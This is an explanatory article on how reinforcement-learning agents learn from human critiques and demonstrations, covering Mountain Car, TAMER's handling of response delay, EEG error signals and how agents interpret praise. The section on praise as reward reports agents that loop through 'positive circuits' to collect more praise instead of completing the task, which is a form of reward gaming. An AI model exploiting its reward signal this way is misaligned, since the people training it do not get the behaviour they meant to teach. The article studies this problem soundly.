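# Human critiques and human demonstrations as feedback for learning agents

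## Two ways for a person to teach an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called its environment. Most such agents learn from a score that a programmer has written into the environment, and they may need hundreds or thousands of attempts before they act well. A human trainer who watches the agent can shorten this process or replace the score altogether. The trainer can critique the agent by judging what it has just done ("good", "bad", or a number), or demonstrate by supplying the action herself.

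A critique comes after the action, so the agent has to work out which action it refers to and what the judgement means. A demonstration shows the agent which action to take, but the trainer has to know what to do and be able to do it in time.

### A car in a valley

In Mountain Car, one of the oldest test problems in the field, a car sits in a valley between two hills and has to reach the top of the right-hand one. The car's engine is too weak to drive it straight up, so the car must rock back and forth until it has enough speed.

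At every moment the car is in some state, which here consists of two numbers: its position x and its velocity v. The agent has three actions, which are to accelerate left (a = −1), to coast (a = 0) and to accelerate right (a = +1). In the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, a standard current version, the next state follows from two equations:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001\,a_t - 0.0025\cos(3x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}$$

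The engine can add 0.001 to the velocity in one step, but the steepest part of the hill takes away 0.0025, so full throttle from the valley floor fails.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) uses a very short policy as the correct answer for Mountain Car, which is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving and to pick a direction at random when it stands still. An untrained agent has to find this policy from reward, a number that the environment returns after each step. The reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top, so the agent collects the most reward by getting there in the fewest steps.

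A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of future rewards. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ to the power k. With γ = 0.9, the value in Bignold and colleagues' experiment, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

Work on human feedback often refers to the advantage of an action. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) defines this as the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action and then following its policy, minus the total it can expect from following its policy all along. Suppose the current policy needs 120 more steps on average from some state, and accelerating left there would reduce that to 110. Ignoring the discount, accelerating left has an advantage of +10. The same action could have an advantage near zero once the agent has learned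 to choose it.

The car also acted too fast for trainers to label single actions. In the experiments in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), it took an action about every 150 milliseconds.

### The same trainer, four ways

Suppose the car has climbed partway up the right-hand hill, stalled, and started to roll back to the left. The agent now accelerates right. This is a mistake because it slows the car, which needs speed to climb the opposite slope.

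When a trainer who gives critiques presses a key for "bad", she tells the agent that something it did was wrong, but the agent has to find out for itself what would have been right.

The trainer could also give action advice, telling the agent which action to take next, such as "left". In Bignold and colleagues' version, the agent follows this advice on the next step and returns to its own policy when the trainer gives none.

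Or she could take the controls, drive the car down through the valley and up the left-hand slope, and then let go. A takeover like this usually also implies a judgement, since people tend to take over when they dislike what they see.

Finally, she could have driven the car to the top herself before the agent tried, while the computer recorded each state and the key she pressed in it. This is a full demonstration, and the agent learns from the recorded pairs. Full demonstrations, action advice and takeovers all count as demonstrations here because a human chooses the action in each.

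Researchers have not settled on terms for these kinds of teaching. Bignold and colleagues call advice "evaluative" or "informative". Knox and Stone call training by approval and disapproval "shaping", a word from the study of animal learning. Some authors use "critique" only for marking the good and bad parts of a recorded run.

### How much one signal carries

Information theory gives a rough way to compare critiques and demonstrations. If the agent has n possible actions and the trainer is equally likely to name any of them, naming one carries log₂(n) bits. With eight actions, that is 3 bits. As Bignold and colleagues point out, a yes/no critique carries at most 1 bit, however many actions there are.

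A yes/no critique carries a full bit only when both answers are equally likely, which is rare during training. Suppose an agent picks at random among eight actions, exactly one of which is right. A "good" identifies the right action but comes only one time in eight, while a "bad" rules out one action and leaves seven. On average, such a critique carries about 0.54 bits. If an agent already acts correctly nine times in ten, the average is even lower, about 0.47 bits, because the answer is usually predictable. Advice also carries less information once the agent can predict it.

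Mistakes also reduce the information in a critique. *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, tested this with a simulated trainer, a program that labels actions "right" or "wrong" in place of a person and is sometimes mistaken. If 80% of the labels are correct, each one carries at most 0.28 bits. At 55%, which the paper also tested, each carries less than 0.01 bits, and the agent would need a very large number of labels to learn anything. Demonstrations lose information in a similar way when a person names actions carelessly, so the effect of mistakes doesn't by itself favour demonstrations.

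Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, count the responses open to a trainer under different kinds of feedback. Reward and punishment allow two. A demonstration of T steps allows as many as the number of actions raised to the power T. A Mountain Car run of 100 steps, which takes about fifteen seconds at Knox and Stone's speed, has 3¹⁰⁰ possible demonstrations, or 158 bits, against 1 bit for a thumbs-up on the whole run. The true figure for a demonstration is far lower, because the count treats every step as an independent choice. A driver who knows how to solve the task holds one key until the car turns around and then holds the other, so most of her keypresses are predictable from the ones before.

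The gap is small for the car, where three actions give log₂(3), or 1.58 bits, per piece of advice. There was no gap in Bignold and colleagues' trial, because people giving advice could choose only "left" or "right" and people giving critiques could choose only "agree" or "disagree". Both groups could therefore convey at most 1 bit per keypress, so the number of options does not explain any difference in how well or how long they taught.

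### Judging and doing

The main argument for critiques is that a trainer can give them without being able to perform the task well. Zhang and colleagues compare the critic to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but whose comments still help. They add that such guidance may even help the learner perform better than a demonstration alone would.

Knox and Stone give examples where a person cannot demonstrate the task. A robot may have more moving parts than any simple set of controls can handle, and flying a simulated helicopter takes an expert. In both cases an ordinary person can still see whether the machine is doing well. Action advice doesn't require skill at the controls, but the trainer must still know the right action, and Knox and Stone expect that she will sometimes see that the agent did badly without being able to tell why. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021),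 in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, go further and say that a trainer who gives advice should know a nearly optimal policy.

Bignold and colleagues write that people who give critiques need not know the solution to the problem, only whether the result of an action was good. Mountain Car is a difficult case for that claim because the car has to drive away from the goal in order to reach it. Someone who didn't know this would probably punish the car for reversing, which would teach it to fail. Bignold and colleagues avoided the problem by explaining the solution to all their participants, including the critics, in a five-minute introduction, so their trial is not evidence that critics can manage without knowing it.

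The advantage of judging over doing seems to depend on how much behaviour the trainer judges at once. Judging a single push of the engine takes nearly the same knowledge as choosing it, while judging a whole run takes almost none, since anyone can see that the car reached the top and roughly how long it took. But a judgement of a whole run covers a hundred actions, and the trainer has not said which of them led to it, so the agent has more to work out.

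### Before the act and after it

A demonstration determines the agent's next action. When the trainer says "left", the car goes left, so it is clear which action goes with which state. A critique judges an action the agent has already taken. The agent must make a mistake before the trainer can object to it, which is harmless in a simulated valley but dangerous on a road. It must also happen on the right action before the trainer can praise it.

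Acting early also has a drawback. Bignold and colleagues note that advice can steer the agent away from some actions entirely. If the advice is wrong, the agent may never try the action that would have revealed the mistake.

Critiques refer to past actions, which creates three difficulties. First, they arrive late, because people need time to see, judge and press a key, and the car has moved on by then. Second, their meaning is ambiguous. "Good" might be a quantity for the agent to collect, a statement that the action was correct, or a remark that it was better than last time, and each reading leads to different learning. Third, the agent must decide which earlier actions a signal should strengthen or weaken, and by how much, a problem called credit assignment. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi observe that a critique always lags behind the action and may refer to one state or to an entire sequence.

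Demonstrations also have problems. The agent can copy the trainer's errors along with her skill, a recording covers only the situations she drove through, and she may take over from the agent several seconds after the trouble started.

All three difficulties with critiques turned up in one of the earliest agents to learn from people outside the lab. Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based chat world. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let users train it from May to October 2000. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users to each other, starting a word game or staying silent. Anyone present could reward or punish it by typing a command, and a "hug" or a "spank" counted as a weaker reward or punishment. It took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions.

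The program credited all incoming feedback to its current action. This was sometimes wrong, because some users were rewarding or punishing Cobot's replies to people who spoke to it. The average reward per step, the usual measure of success, fell as training went on, even though Cobot was learning. Its most active trainer, who gave feedback on 594 occasions, liked a word game called a roll call, and the policy Cobot learned for that user chose roll calls with probability 0.99. Isbell and colleagues suggest that the reward fell because people's tastes drifted and because users saw no need to keep giving feedback once Cobot had learned what they wanted. The data don't distinguish these satisfied users from users who stopped because they were bored.

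Cobot, whose results were published in 2001, treated human reward as an ordinary reward signal to be maximised over time. Later that decade, Thomaz and Breazeal described a virtual kitchen agent that added the trainer's reward to the environment's own. Knox and Stone objected in 2009 that the two signals contain different information, and built TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's approval and keeps it separate from any other reward. In 2013 Griffith and colleagues stopped treating human feedback as reward and instead treated "right" and "wrong" as labels on the action just performed. By the time *Newtonian Action Advice* was published in 2018, the standard view was that critiques teach more efficiently when treated as information about the policy than as reward. Because of work on language models, the most common signal is now the preference comparison, in which a person says which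 of two pieces of behaviour is better. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Metz, Lindner and colleagues call this a very limited way for people to express themselves and argue for a wider range of feedback, though they add that matching feedback to the actions it concerns is still a challenge.

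## Response delay: which moment a critique refers to

The Mountain Car agent acts every 150 milliseconds, so a trainer who reacts in half a second presses the key for "bad" three or four actions after the one she disliked. If the agent applied her signal to its latest action, it would usually learn about the wrong one.

### From seeing to pressing

Response delay is the time between an event and the human signal about it, and consists of noticing, judging and pressing the key.

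Psychologists measure the first and last parts together by asking people to press a button as soon as anything appears on a screen. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand this way. Participants took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after subtracting monitor and mouse lag. Noticing the target took about 131 milliseconds and moving the finger took the rest. The standard deviation between participants was only 27 milliseconds, and the oldest group (59 to 65) was about 21 milliseconds slower than the youngest. So if two trainers differ by several tenths of a second, the difference probably comes from judging.

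Knox and Stone assume that people cannot respond in less than 0.2 seconds, so in their system, TAMER, no signal can refer to anything more recent than that. In the New Zealand figures, though, 0.2 seconds is near the average for a very easy response. The youngest group's corrected average was 0.2 seconds, so many of their presses must have been faster. But these people knew what to wait for and had nothing to decide, whereas a trainer has to judge first, so 0.2 seconds is still a reasonable minimum for a critique.

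It's harder to say how long the judging takes. Knox and Stone rely on experiments that William Hockley published in 1984, in which people searched for an item either on a screen or in memory. Adding items to the screen delayed even the fastest responses, while adding items to remember hardly changed the fastest responses but made the slow ones much slower. A long tail of slow responses is normal even for simple reactions, according to *Differential Functional Changes in Visual Performance during Acute Exposure to Microgravity Analogue*, which cites average reaction times between 200 and 600 milliseconds. A trainer watching a cluttered display and making hard judgements would probably respond more slowly overall and occasionally very late.

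Later TAMER work uses a delay range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal used this range for a wheeled robot and described the delay as the time a trainer needs to make an evaluation and communicate it. They took the range from earlier work and did not measure their own trainer's delay.

### How TAMER learns

TAMER stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". It contains a model, written Ĥ(s, a), that predicts what signal the trainer would give for taking action a in state s. At each time step the program goes through the same short loop:

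1. It checks whether the trainer has pressed a key since the last step. If she has, it compares her signal h with the model's prediction and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.
2. It reads the new state and asks the model for a prediction for every available action.
3. It takes the action with the highest prediction, a = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a).

If the trainer gives no signal, the model stays as it is. Knox and Stone chose this because a silent trainer may have looked away, or may be satisfied and have stopped training.

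TAMER does not add up future signals, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. The reasoning is that a person who judges a push of the engine has already considered where it leads, so her signal already accounts for the push's later effects. The timing problem is therefore much smaller than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a reward for reaching the hilltop could belong to any of a hundred earlier pushes. A critique refers to something that happened in the last second or so.

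The agent also doesn't try actions at random. If it keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer keeps punishing it until the prediction for that action falls below that for another, and the agent switches. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their tests, but note that it fails when the trainer doesn't know about a good action.

### Dividing one signal among several steps

Since a trainer can't label single actions at the car's speed, the agent has to divide each signal among the recent steps.

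TAMER does this with a probability density f(x) over delays, where x is the number of seconds between the event and the signal. Count the steps backwards from the signal, so that step 1 is the newest. Step i began tᵢ seconds before the signal and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, with t₀ = 0. The credit of step i is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it:

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i = 1$$

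The credits sum to 1 because Knox and Stone assume that each signal refers to exactly one step. They concede that this will sometimes be false, but expect little harm because the credit goes to several neighbouring steps.

The Mountain Car experiments treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely, which gives a uniform density with height 1/0.4 = 2.5. Suppose the signal arrives just as a 0.15-second step ends. That step covers delays from 0 to 0.15 seconds, all below the 0.2-second minimum, so its credit is 0. The step before it covers 0.15 to 0.30 seconds, but only the part from 0.20 to 0.30 counts, so its credit is 0.10 × 2.5 = 0.25. The two steps before that lie entirely inside the range and get 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.375 each.

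Knox and Stone also give an example of a density with a tail, gamma(2.0, 0.28), which rises quickly to a peak at 0.28 seconds and then falls slowly, with an average of 0.56 seconds. Its shape is closer to that of measured reaction times, and *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) still used it for training by voice. A plain gamma density starts at zero seconds, so the last column of the table cuts it off below the 0.2-second floor and scales up the rest.

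| Time before the signal | Uniform, 0.2–0.6 s | Uniform, 0.2–0.8 s | Gamma(2.0, 0.28), cut at 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 s (newest step) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 s | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0.30–0.45 s | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 0.45–0.60 s | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.60–0.75 s | 0 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.75–0.90 s | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| older | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The gamma density gives 44% of the credit to steps that the first uniform density ignores completely.

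The credits then enter the model's update. In the 2009 version the model is linear, meaning that it describes each step by a list of numbers x and predicts the signal as a weighted sum w · x. The program blends the recent steps into one, using the credits as proportions, and corrects the weights by the error on the blend:

$$\bar{x} = \sum_i c_i x_i, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w\cdot\bar{x})\,\bar{x}$$

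Here α is the size of the correction. In the simplest case, the model stores a separate number for each pair of state and action, all starting at zero. With α = 0.2 and a signal of −1, the four predictions in the worked example change by 0, −0.05, −0.075 and −0.075. In practice, the car often repeats an action through neighbouring states, so much of the credit goes to nearly the same states and actions however the program divides it.

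The robot version of TAMER instead treats each step as its own training example, whose label is the sum of the shares that step received from every nearby signal.

### When the density is wrong

The division matters most when the agent has just changed its action. Suppose the car is rolling left and the agent accelerates right for one step, which is a mistake, then accelerates left for four steps, which is correct. The trainer's "bad" arrives at the end of the fourth correct step, about 0.7 seconds after the mistake. The 0.2–0.6 density assigns all of the punishment to the correct steps. The 0.2–0.8 density assigns a quarter of it to the mistake, and the gamma density assigns about a seventh.

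Even the better densities assign most of the blame to the wrong actions here. TAMER can still learn because the mistake receives some of the blame every time the trainer objects to it, while the rest falls on whatever the agent happened to do next. Over many signals those errors tend to cancel, unless the agent usually does the same thing after a mistake. If the density is too narrow, the mistake receives no blame, however often the trainer objects.

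Physical robots add a delay of their own. Nexi, the robot that Knox and colleagues trained, took a moment to change its movement after its program chose a new action. Suppose this lag is half a second and the program switches from turning to driving forward. The trainer sees the robot still turning 0.3 seconds after the switch, dislikes it, and presses "bad" 0.6 seconds later. The program had already selected driving forward for the whole period between 0.8 and 0.2 seconds before the signal, so it applies the critique entirely to driving forward. Knox and colleagues addressed this by making each turn last 2.5 seconds and every other action 1.5 seconds, so that the trainer could see each one clearly. They also made the robot repeat its last action when two predictions tied, which reduced the number of ambiguous switches.

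A wrong delay density probably does less damage when the trainer judges recordings, because misplaced credit can't change the rest of the recording. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (Poole and Lee, 2026) used recordings with a fixed credit window of 600 milliseconds. One person watched replays in which people had steered a simulated agent around a goal without reaching it, and marked good and bad behaviour. The agent then learned from both the recordings and the marks.

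### TAMER's trials in 2009

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two games with people who knew nothing about the algorithm. At least a quarter of the trainers in each game could not program.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and the results come from their third run, after two for practice. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. The closest comparable learner in the paper cleared 5 lines by that point and took 120 games to reach 50. A variant that its developers had rejected reached about 42 lines in the third game but then got worse. Methods that tried out whole policies over thousands of games eventually did far better than TAMER. One learned almost nothing in the first 500 games but reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000. Most of the trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think the agent could improve further.

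The Tetris result supports TAMER's claim that agents can learn quickly from people, but it did not test the credit formula. The agent placed less than one piece per second, so Knox and Stone used the simple version, which applies each signal to the last placement.

TAMER agents used the formula in Mountain Car, where nineteen people each trained three agents for twenty episodes, with the first agent as practice. The experiment compared them with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learned from the game's reward alone. One version was tuned to do well over three episodes and the other over twenty. TAMER agents outperformed the first version throughout and the second for the first five episodes, after which they were about level with the second. Performance depended heavily on the trainer. Agents with the five best trainers outperformed both versions, and agents with the five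 worst did somewhat worse than the twenty-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

These results show that people could train a fast agent with the formula in place. Knox and Stone did not run Mountain Car without the formula, so the trial doesn't show how much of the result was due to it rather than to the trainers or the rest of TAMER.

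### Random delay in simulation

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) compared agents with and without delayed feedback. The trainer was simulated, so the delay could be set exactly. The main task was an eight-by-eight maze with the goal five steps from the start. The simulated trainer gave +1 when a move brought the agent closer to the goal and −1 when it didn't. In the delayed condition, the signal arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6, and two steps late with probability 0.1.

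Their baseline was DQN, or deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the total future reward of each action. It learned only from the maze itself, which paid 1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 for each step. A second agent added the trainer's signal to this reward as though it were always immediate. The third was Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER. DQN-TAMER, the new method, trained one network on the maze's reward (Q) and another on the trainer's signals (H), and chose the action with the highest combined score:

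$$a = \arg\max_a \;\alpha_q\,Q(s,a) + \alpha_h\,H(s,a)$$

Both weights started at 1, and the program multiplied the human weight by 0.9999 at every step, which halves it about every 6,900 steps. The agent therefore followed the trainer early on and relied on its own experience later. DQN-TAMER gave equal probability to a signal being zero, one or two steps late. These odds were deliberately wrong, because a real agent wouldn't know the true odds either.

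Across 30 runs per condition, adding the trainer's signal to the reward beat plain DQN when there was no delay. With delay, the two did about equally well. DQN-TAMER outperformed the other methods, even with the wrong odds. Part of its lead may come from keeping the human signal in a separate network, so the experiment doesn't show how much its treatment of delay contributed.

In describing the problem, Arakawa and colleagues write that ignoring the delay can make human feedback harmful. Their maze comparison supports the weaker claim that late feedback stopped helping when it was treated as immediate.

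A rough calculation suggests why. If the agent treats every signal as immediate, it assigns 70% of them to the wrong move. Early in training, the moves are close to random and about half of them are good, so a misplaced signal still labels its move correctly about half the time. Overall, 65% of the labels are correct (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5). Such a label carries at most 0.07 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a perfect label, so the agent has little to learn from.

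Late feedback does real harm only if most of the labels are wrong. This can happen when an agent alternates between stepping away from the goal and stepping back toward it, because feedback that arrives one step late punishes the step toward the goal and rewards the step away. With the odds in this experiment, 60% of the labels would be wrong, and the agent would learn to prefer stepping away. TAMER agents have some tendency to alternate like this because punishment makes them switch actions.

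The simulated delays were also short, averaging 0.8 steps and never exceeding two, whereas a person training the car is often three or four steps late.

### A fixed shift

A simpler method is to assume that the trainer is always late by the same amount and to move each signal back by that much. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) did this in *GUIDE*, where 50 trainers rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse along a scale. Because this produces a continuous curve of ratings instead of separate key presses, the program shifts the whole curve back in time. The shift was 2 seconds for a bowling game and 1 second for two maze games, both above the 0.2–0.8 second range. The researchers chose these values by trying the games themselves. The version of Deep TAMER they used for comparison spread credit over 0.2 to 4 seconds in bowling and 0.2 to 1 second in the mazes.

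With separate key presses, a fixed shift puts all the credit on one step. If the true delays in the car example are uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, the best fixed shift picks the right step 37.5% of the time and gives it no credit otherwise. Spreading the credit gives the right step a share every time, which averages 0.25² + 0.375² + 0.375², or about 34%. The two methods are nearly equal on average, but their errors have different effects. A shift that is wrong by 150 milliseconds for a particular trainer will miss by a full step on almost every signal she gives, while a spread that is somewhat too wide only reduces the right step's share.

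A shift makes more sense for continuous ratings, because a trainer who holds the mouse high through a good stretch of play mostly rates the right actions even if the timing is slightly off. GUIDE trained much better agents than Deep TAMER in the mazes, but it also used finer ratings and added the game's own reward, so its success is weak evidence for the shift.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues say that the delay varies between people and tasks. They gave each trainer a reflex test, and in a hide-and-seek game, the fastest-moving of the three, trainers with quicker reflexes produced better agents. They attribute this to quick trainers' ratings lining up better with the actions they refer to. If so, measuring each person's delay at the start and setting the shift to match should help slower trainers. They didn't test this, and research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly moved towards signals that don't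 need a key press.

### Reading errors from the brain

When a person sees something go wrong, the electrical activity of her brain changes in a characteristic way within half a second. This change is called an error-related potential, and electrodes on the scalp can record it using electroencephalography (EEG). Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, put its negative peak between 80 and 300 milliseconds after the event and its positive peak between 200 and 500. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026) found the two peaks near 200 and 300 milliseconds. People in that experiment pressed a button only when they saw an error, so some of the measured difference between errors and non-errors may come from moving the finger.

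The time saved over a quick key press is perhaps only a few tenths of a second. The greater benefit is that the person doesn't have to decide to respond, which removes the most variable part of the delay.

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used such signals to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and move it past obstacles. A classifier estimated the probability p that a stretch of EEG contained an error response, and the arm received 1 − p as part of its reward. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm that was rewarded only for finishing the task and penalized for collisions never succeeded, and one trained with a detailed hand-written reward succeeded in 54%.

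However, the program replayed EEG from an existing dataset of twelve people who had watched a different robot, so nobody was watching the arm. Each two-second stretch began at a moment the experimenters had marked, so the program did not have to work out which event the brain was responding to. In live use, it would have to find that moment itself. Waiting for two seconds of data would also cancel any gain in speed.

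Studies also differ on how much weight the agent should give the signal. Kim and colleagues got their best results with the largest weight they tried. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a robot arm succeeded 22% of the time without EEG and 37% at the best weight, but only 14% at the highest. The spreads were around 40 percentage points, so even the improvement is uncertain.

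*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) measures blood flow in the brain, which changes over seconds, and trains the robot afterwards on a recorded dataset. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) argues that an error response comes only after the error, which may be too late for a car. It therefore trains a model to predict a person's brain response from the image of the road and uses the prediction as part of the reward. Once trained, TAMER's model also predicts feedback on the current action without delay. The timing problem remains in the training data, where someone still has to match each response to the scene that caused it.

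EEG could also help with ordinary key presses. *Behavioral Latency as Weak Event-Time Supervision for EEG Reaction-Time Decoding* (2026) uses observed reaction times to infer when, within each trial, the brain activity behind a response occurred, and it cites earlier methods for estimating how one person's timing varies from trial to trial. The paper doesn't train agents, but a program that could estimate the delay of each press separately would no longer need to assume the same delay density for everyone.

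## What a critique means, and how agents misread it

After an agent matches a "good" to the right moment, it must still work out whether the trainer meant it as a reward to collect, a label marking the action as correct, or a comparison with what the agent usually does. The trainer's habits matter too, because the agent learns little from the praise of someone who praises everything. Experiments have found that people teach in ways that conflict with each of these interpretations.

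### Praise as reward

An agent that treats critiques as ordinary reward estimates how much praise each action will lead to in total:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[h_0 + \gamma h_1 + \gamma^2 h_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here h₀ is the trainer's signal for taking action a in state s, and h₁, h₂ and so on are her signals for the steps that follow. The agent takes the action with the highest total, so it learns the task only if no other behaviour earns more praise than doing the task.

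This condition often fails because people praise more than they punish. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a virtual kitchen robot, to bake a cake. On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive, and most trainers gave more praise than punishment even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone found that 45 of the 46 people who trained TAMER agents in Tetris and Mountain Car gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. The eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game also gave more reward than punishment.

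The trouble comes from circuits, which are sequences of actions that bring the agent back to where it started. If the praise along a circuit outweighs the punishment, the agent gains reward on every lap, whereas reaching the goal ends the episode and any further reward. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. Suppose a circuit gives an average reward of 0.5 per step. Repeating it forever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), which is 5 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 50 when it is 0.99. If the trainer gives 10 for reaching the goal, an agent one step away will take that step in the first case and turn back in the second. With no discounting (γ = 1), the circuit is worth more than any finite reward for reaching the goal.

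Mountain Car probably makes such circuits easy to find, because good driving already consists of rocking back and forth. A car that wastes some speed on each swing can repeatedly earn praise for the same good pushes.

Knox and Stone tested this with the models of human reward that TAMER had learned from 19 Mountain Car trainers. They used each model as the reward for a standard learning algorithm, varied the discount factor γ, and stopped any episode that lasted 400 steps. At γ = 1, all 19 agents ended up with the worst possible score. At γ = 0.99, 18 did. Many had driven well at first but got worse as they learned. Knox and Stone watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and all five went in circles. All 19 models predicted more praise per episode for the agent that valued future reward fully than for the one that ignored it, so the agents were succeeding at the algorithm's objective.

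These trainers had taught agents that considered only the next signal, and they might have taught differently if the agents had also considered later ones. In a second experiment, 42 people therefore trained an agent in a 30-square maze, with the agent using one of five discount factors during training. Agents reached the goal less often as the discount factor rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 was statistically significant, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not, and the groups had only seven to ten people each. Some trainers adapted. One in the γ = 0.9 group noticed that the robot hardly responded to reward and that only punishment worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 sets of feedback contained at least one circuit with net positive reward, including half of those from people who had mostly punished.

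Setting γ to zero, as TAMER does, removes the problem because the agent considers only the next signal. The agent then learns which actions the trainer likes but not what they are for. If something blocks the path she taught, the agent can't work out another because it has no goal.

Knox and Stone (2014) found a partial way around this in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They made the task continue after the agent reached the goal, so finishing no longer ended the praise. Agents could then learn successfully while valuing future reward. The problem came back when the agent updated its estimates mainly for states near its current position, a likely compromise in tasks too large to update everywhere at once.

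### Whether trainers mean it as reward

Perhaps people create circuits that yield net reward only because they don't notice them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues checked this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* by asking trainers what they thought the learner would like. Participants had to teach virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. They saw 24 dogs take one step each, covering every possible move, and responded to each step with feedback ranging from a mild shock to a few treats. Afterwards they judged whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing.

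Thirty-six of the 39 participants produced at least one loop that gave the dog a net reward, by their own account of what dogs like. One six-step loop, which led along the path, through the garden and back to the start, gave a dog 1.20 on average, with the best treat counted as 1 and the shock as −1.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to communicate which actions are correct. About 15 participants fit this description closely, rewarding correct steps and punishing incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. They may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and leaving the direction for later. An agent that maximised their praise could walk back and forth.

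In *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, Ho then had people train dogs that really learned from them. Some of the dogs maximised reward, and others treated each signal as evidence about which action the trainer wanted. In one experiment, the dogs always followed their current policy without trying random actions. All 31 people who trained the simplest signal-reading dog got it to complete at least one perfect run. So did 26 of the 30 people who trained a standard reward-maximising dog, but only 2 of 30 succeeded with a version that initially expected high rewards everywhere. Such an agent tries many options before its expectations fall, so it is more likely to run into a circuit.

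So treating praise as reward can work if the agent doesn't find the circuits, or if the trainer catches it exploiting them. Several trainers in this experiment realised that their dog was seeking treats and cut the rewards for the steps along the way. In another of Ho's experiments, where the dogs acted at random a fifth of the time, trainers mostly kept to their usual habits, probably because the random steps made it harder to see what a dog was trying to do.

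### Praise as a label

Griffith and colleagues avoid circuits by treating each critique as a label on one action. Their algorithm is Advise, and the general approach is called Policy Shaping. They call the labels "policy advice", but Advise learns from critiques rather than action advice, because the agent receives a "right" or "wrong" only after it has acted. *Newtonian Action Advice* accordingly uses Policy Shaping as its method for learning from critique.

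The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence. Suppose the trainer labels an action correctly with probability C, and that before any labels the action is equally likely to be good or bad. She has called it right r times and wrong w times. If the action is good, the probability of those labels is Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ. If it is bad, the probability is (1 − C)ʳCʷ. The probability that the action is good is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

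$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^r(1-C)^w}{C^r(1-C)^w + (1-C)^r C^w} = \frac{C^d}{C^d + (1-C)^d}, \qquad d = r - w$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by Cʷ(1 − C)ʷ gives the second form, which depends only on the difference d between the two counts. With C = 0.8 and d = 2, the probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. An action with five "rights" and three "wrongs" gets the same 0.94. If C is only 0.55, the "rights" must outnumber the "wrongs" by 14 to reach that level.

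In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues also assumed that each state has exactly one best action. A "wrong" for one action then counts in favour of the others. With C = 0.8, each action has a weight of 4ᵈ, and its probability is that weight divided by the sum of the weights. Suppose in some state of Mountain Car, left has d = 2, coasting has d = 0 and right has d = −1. The weights are 16, 1 and 0.25, and the probabilities are about 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01.

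The agent also learns from the game's reward, and it combines the two sources by multiplying the probabilities they give each action. If its own experience assigns probability 0.6 to right and 0.2 each to left and coasting, the combined policy still chooses left with probability 0.90. As the agent gains experience, its own probabilities become more extreme and can override a few labels.

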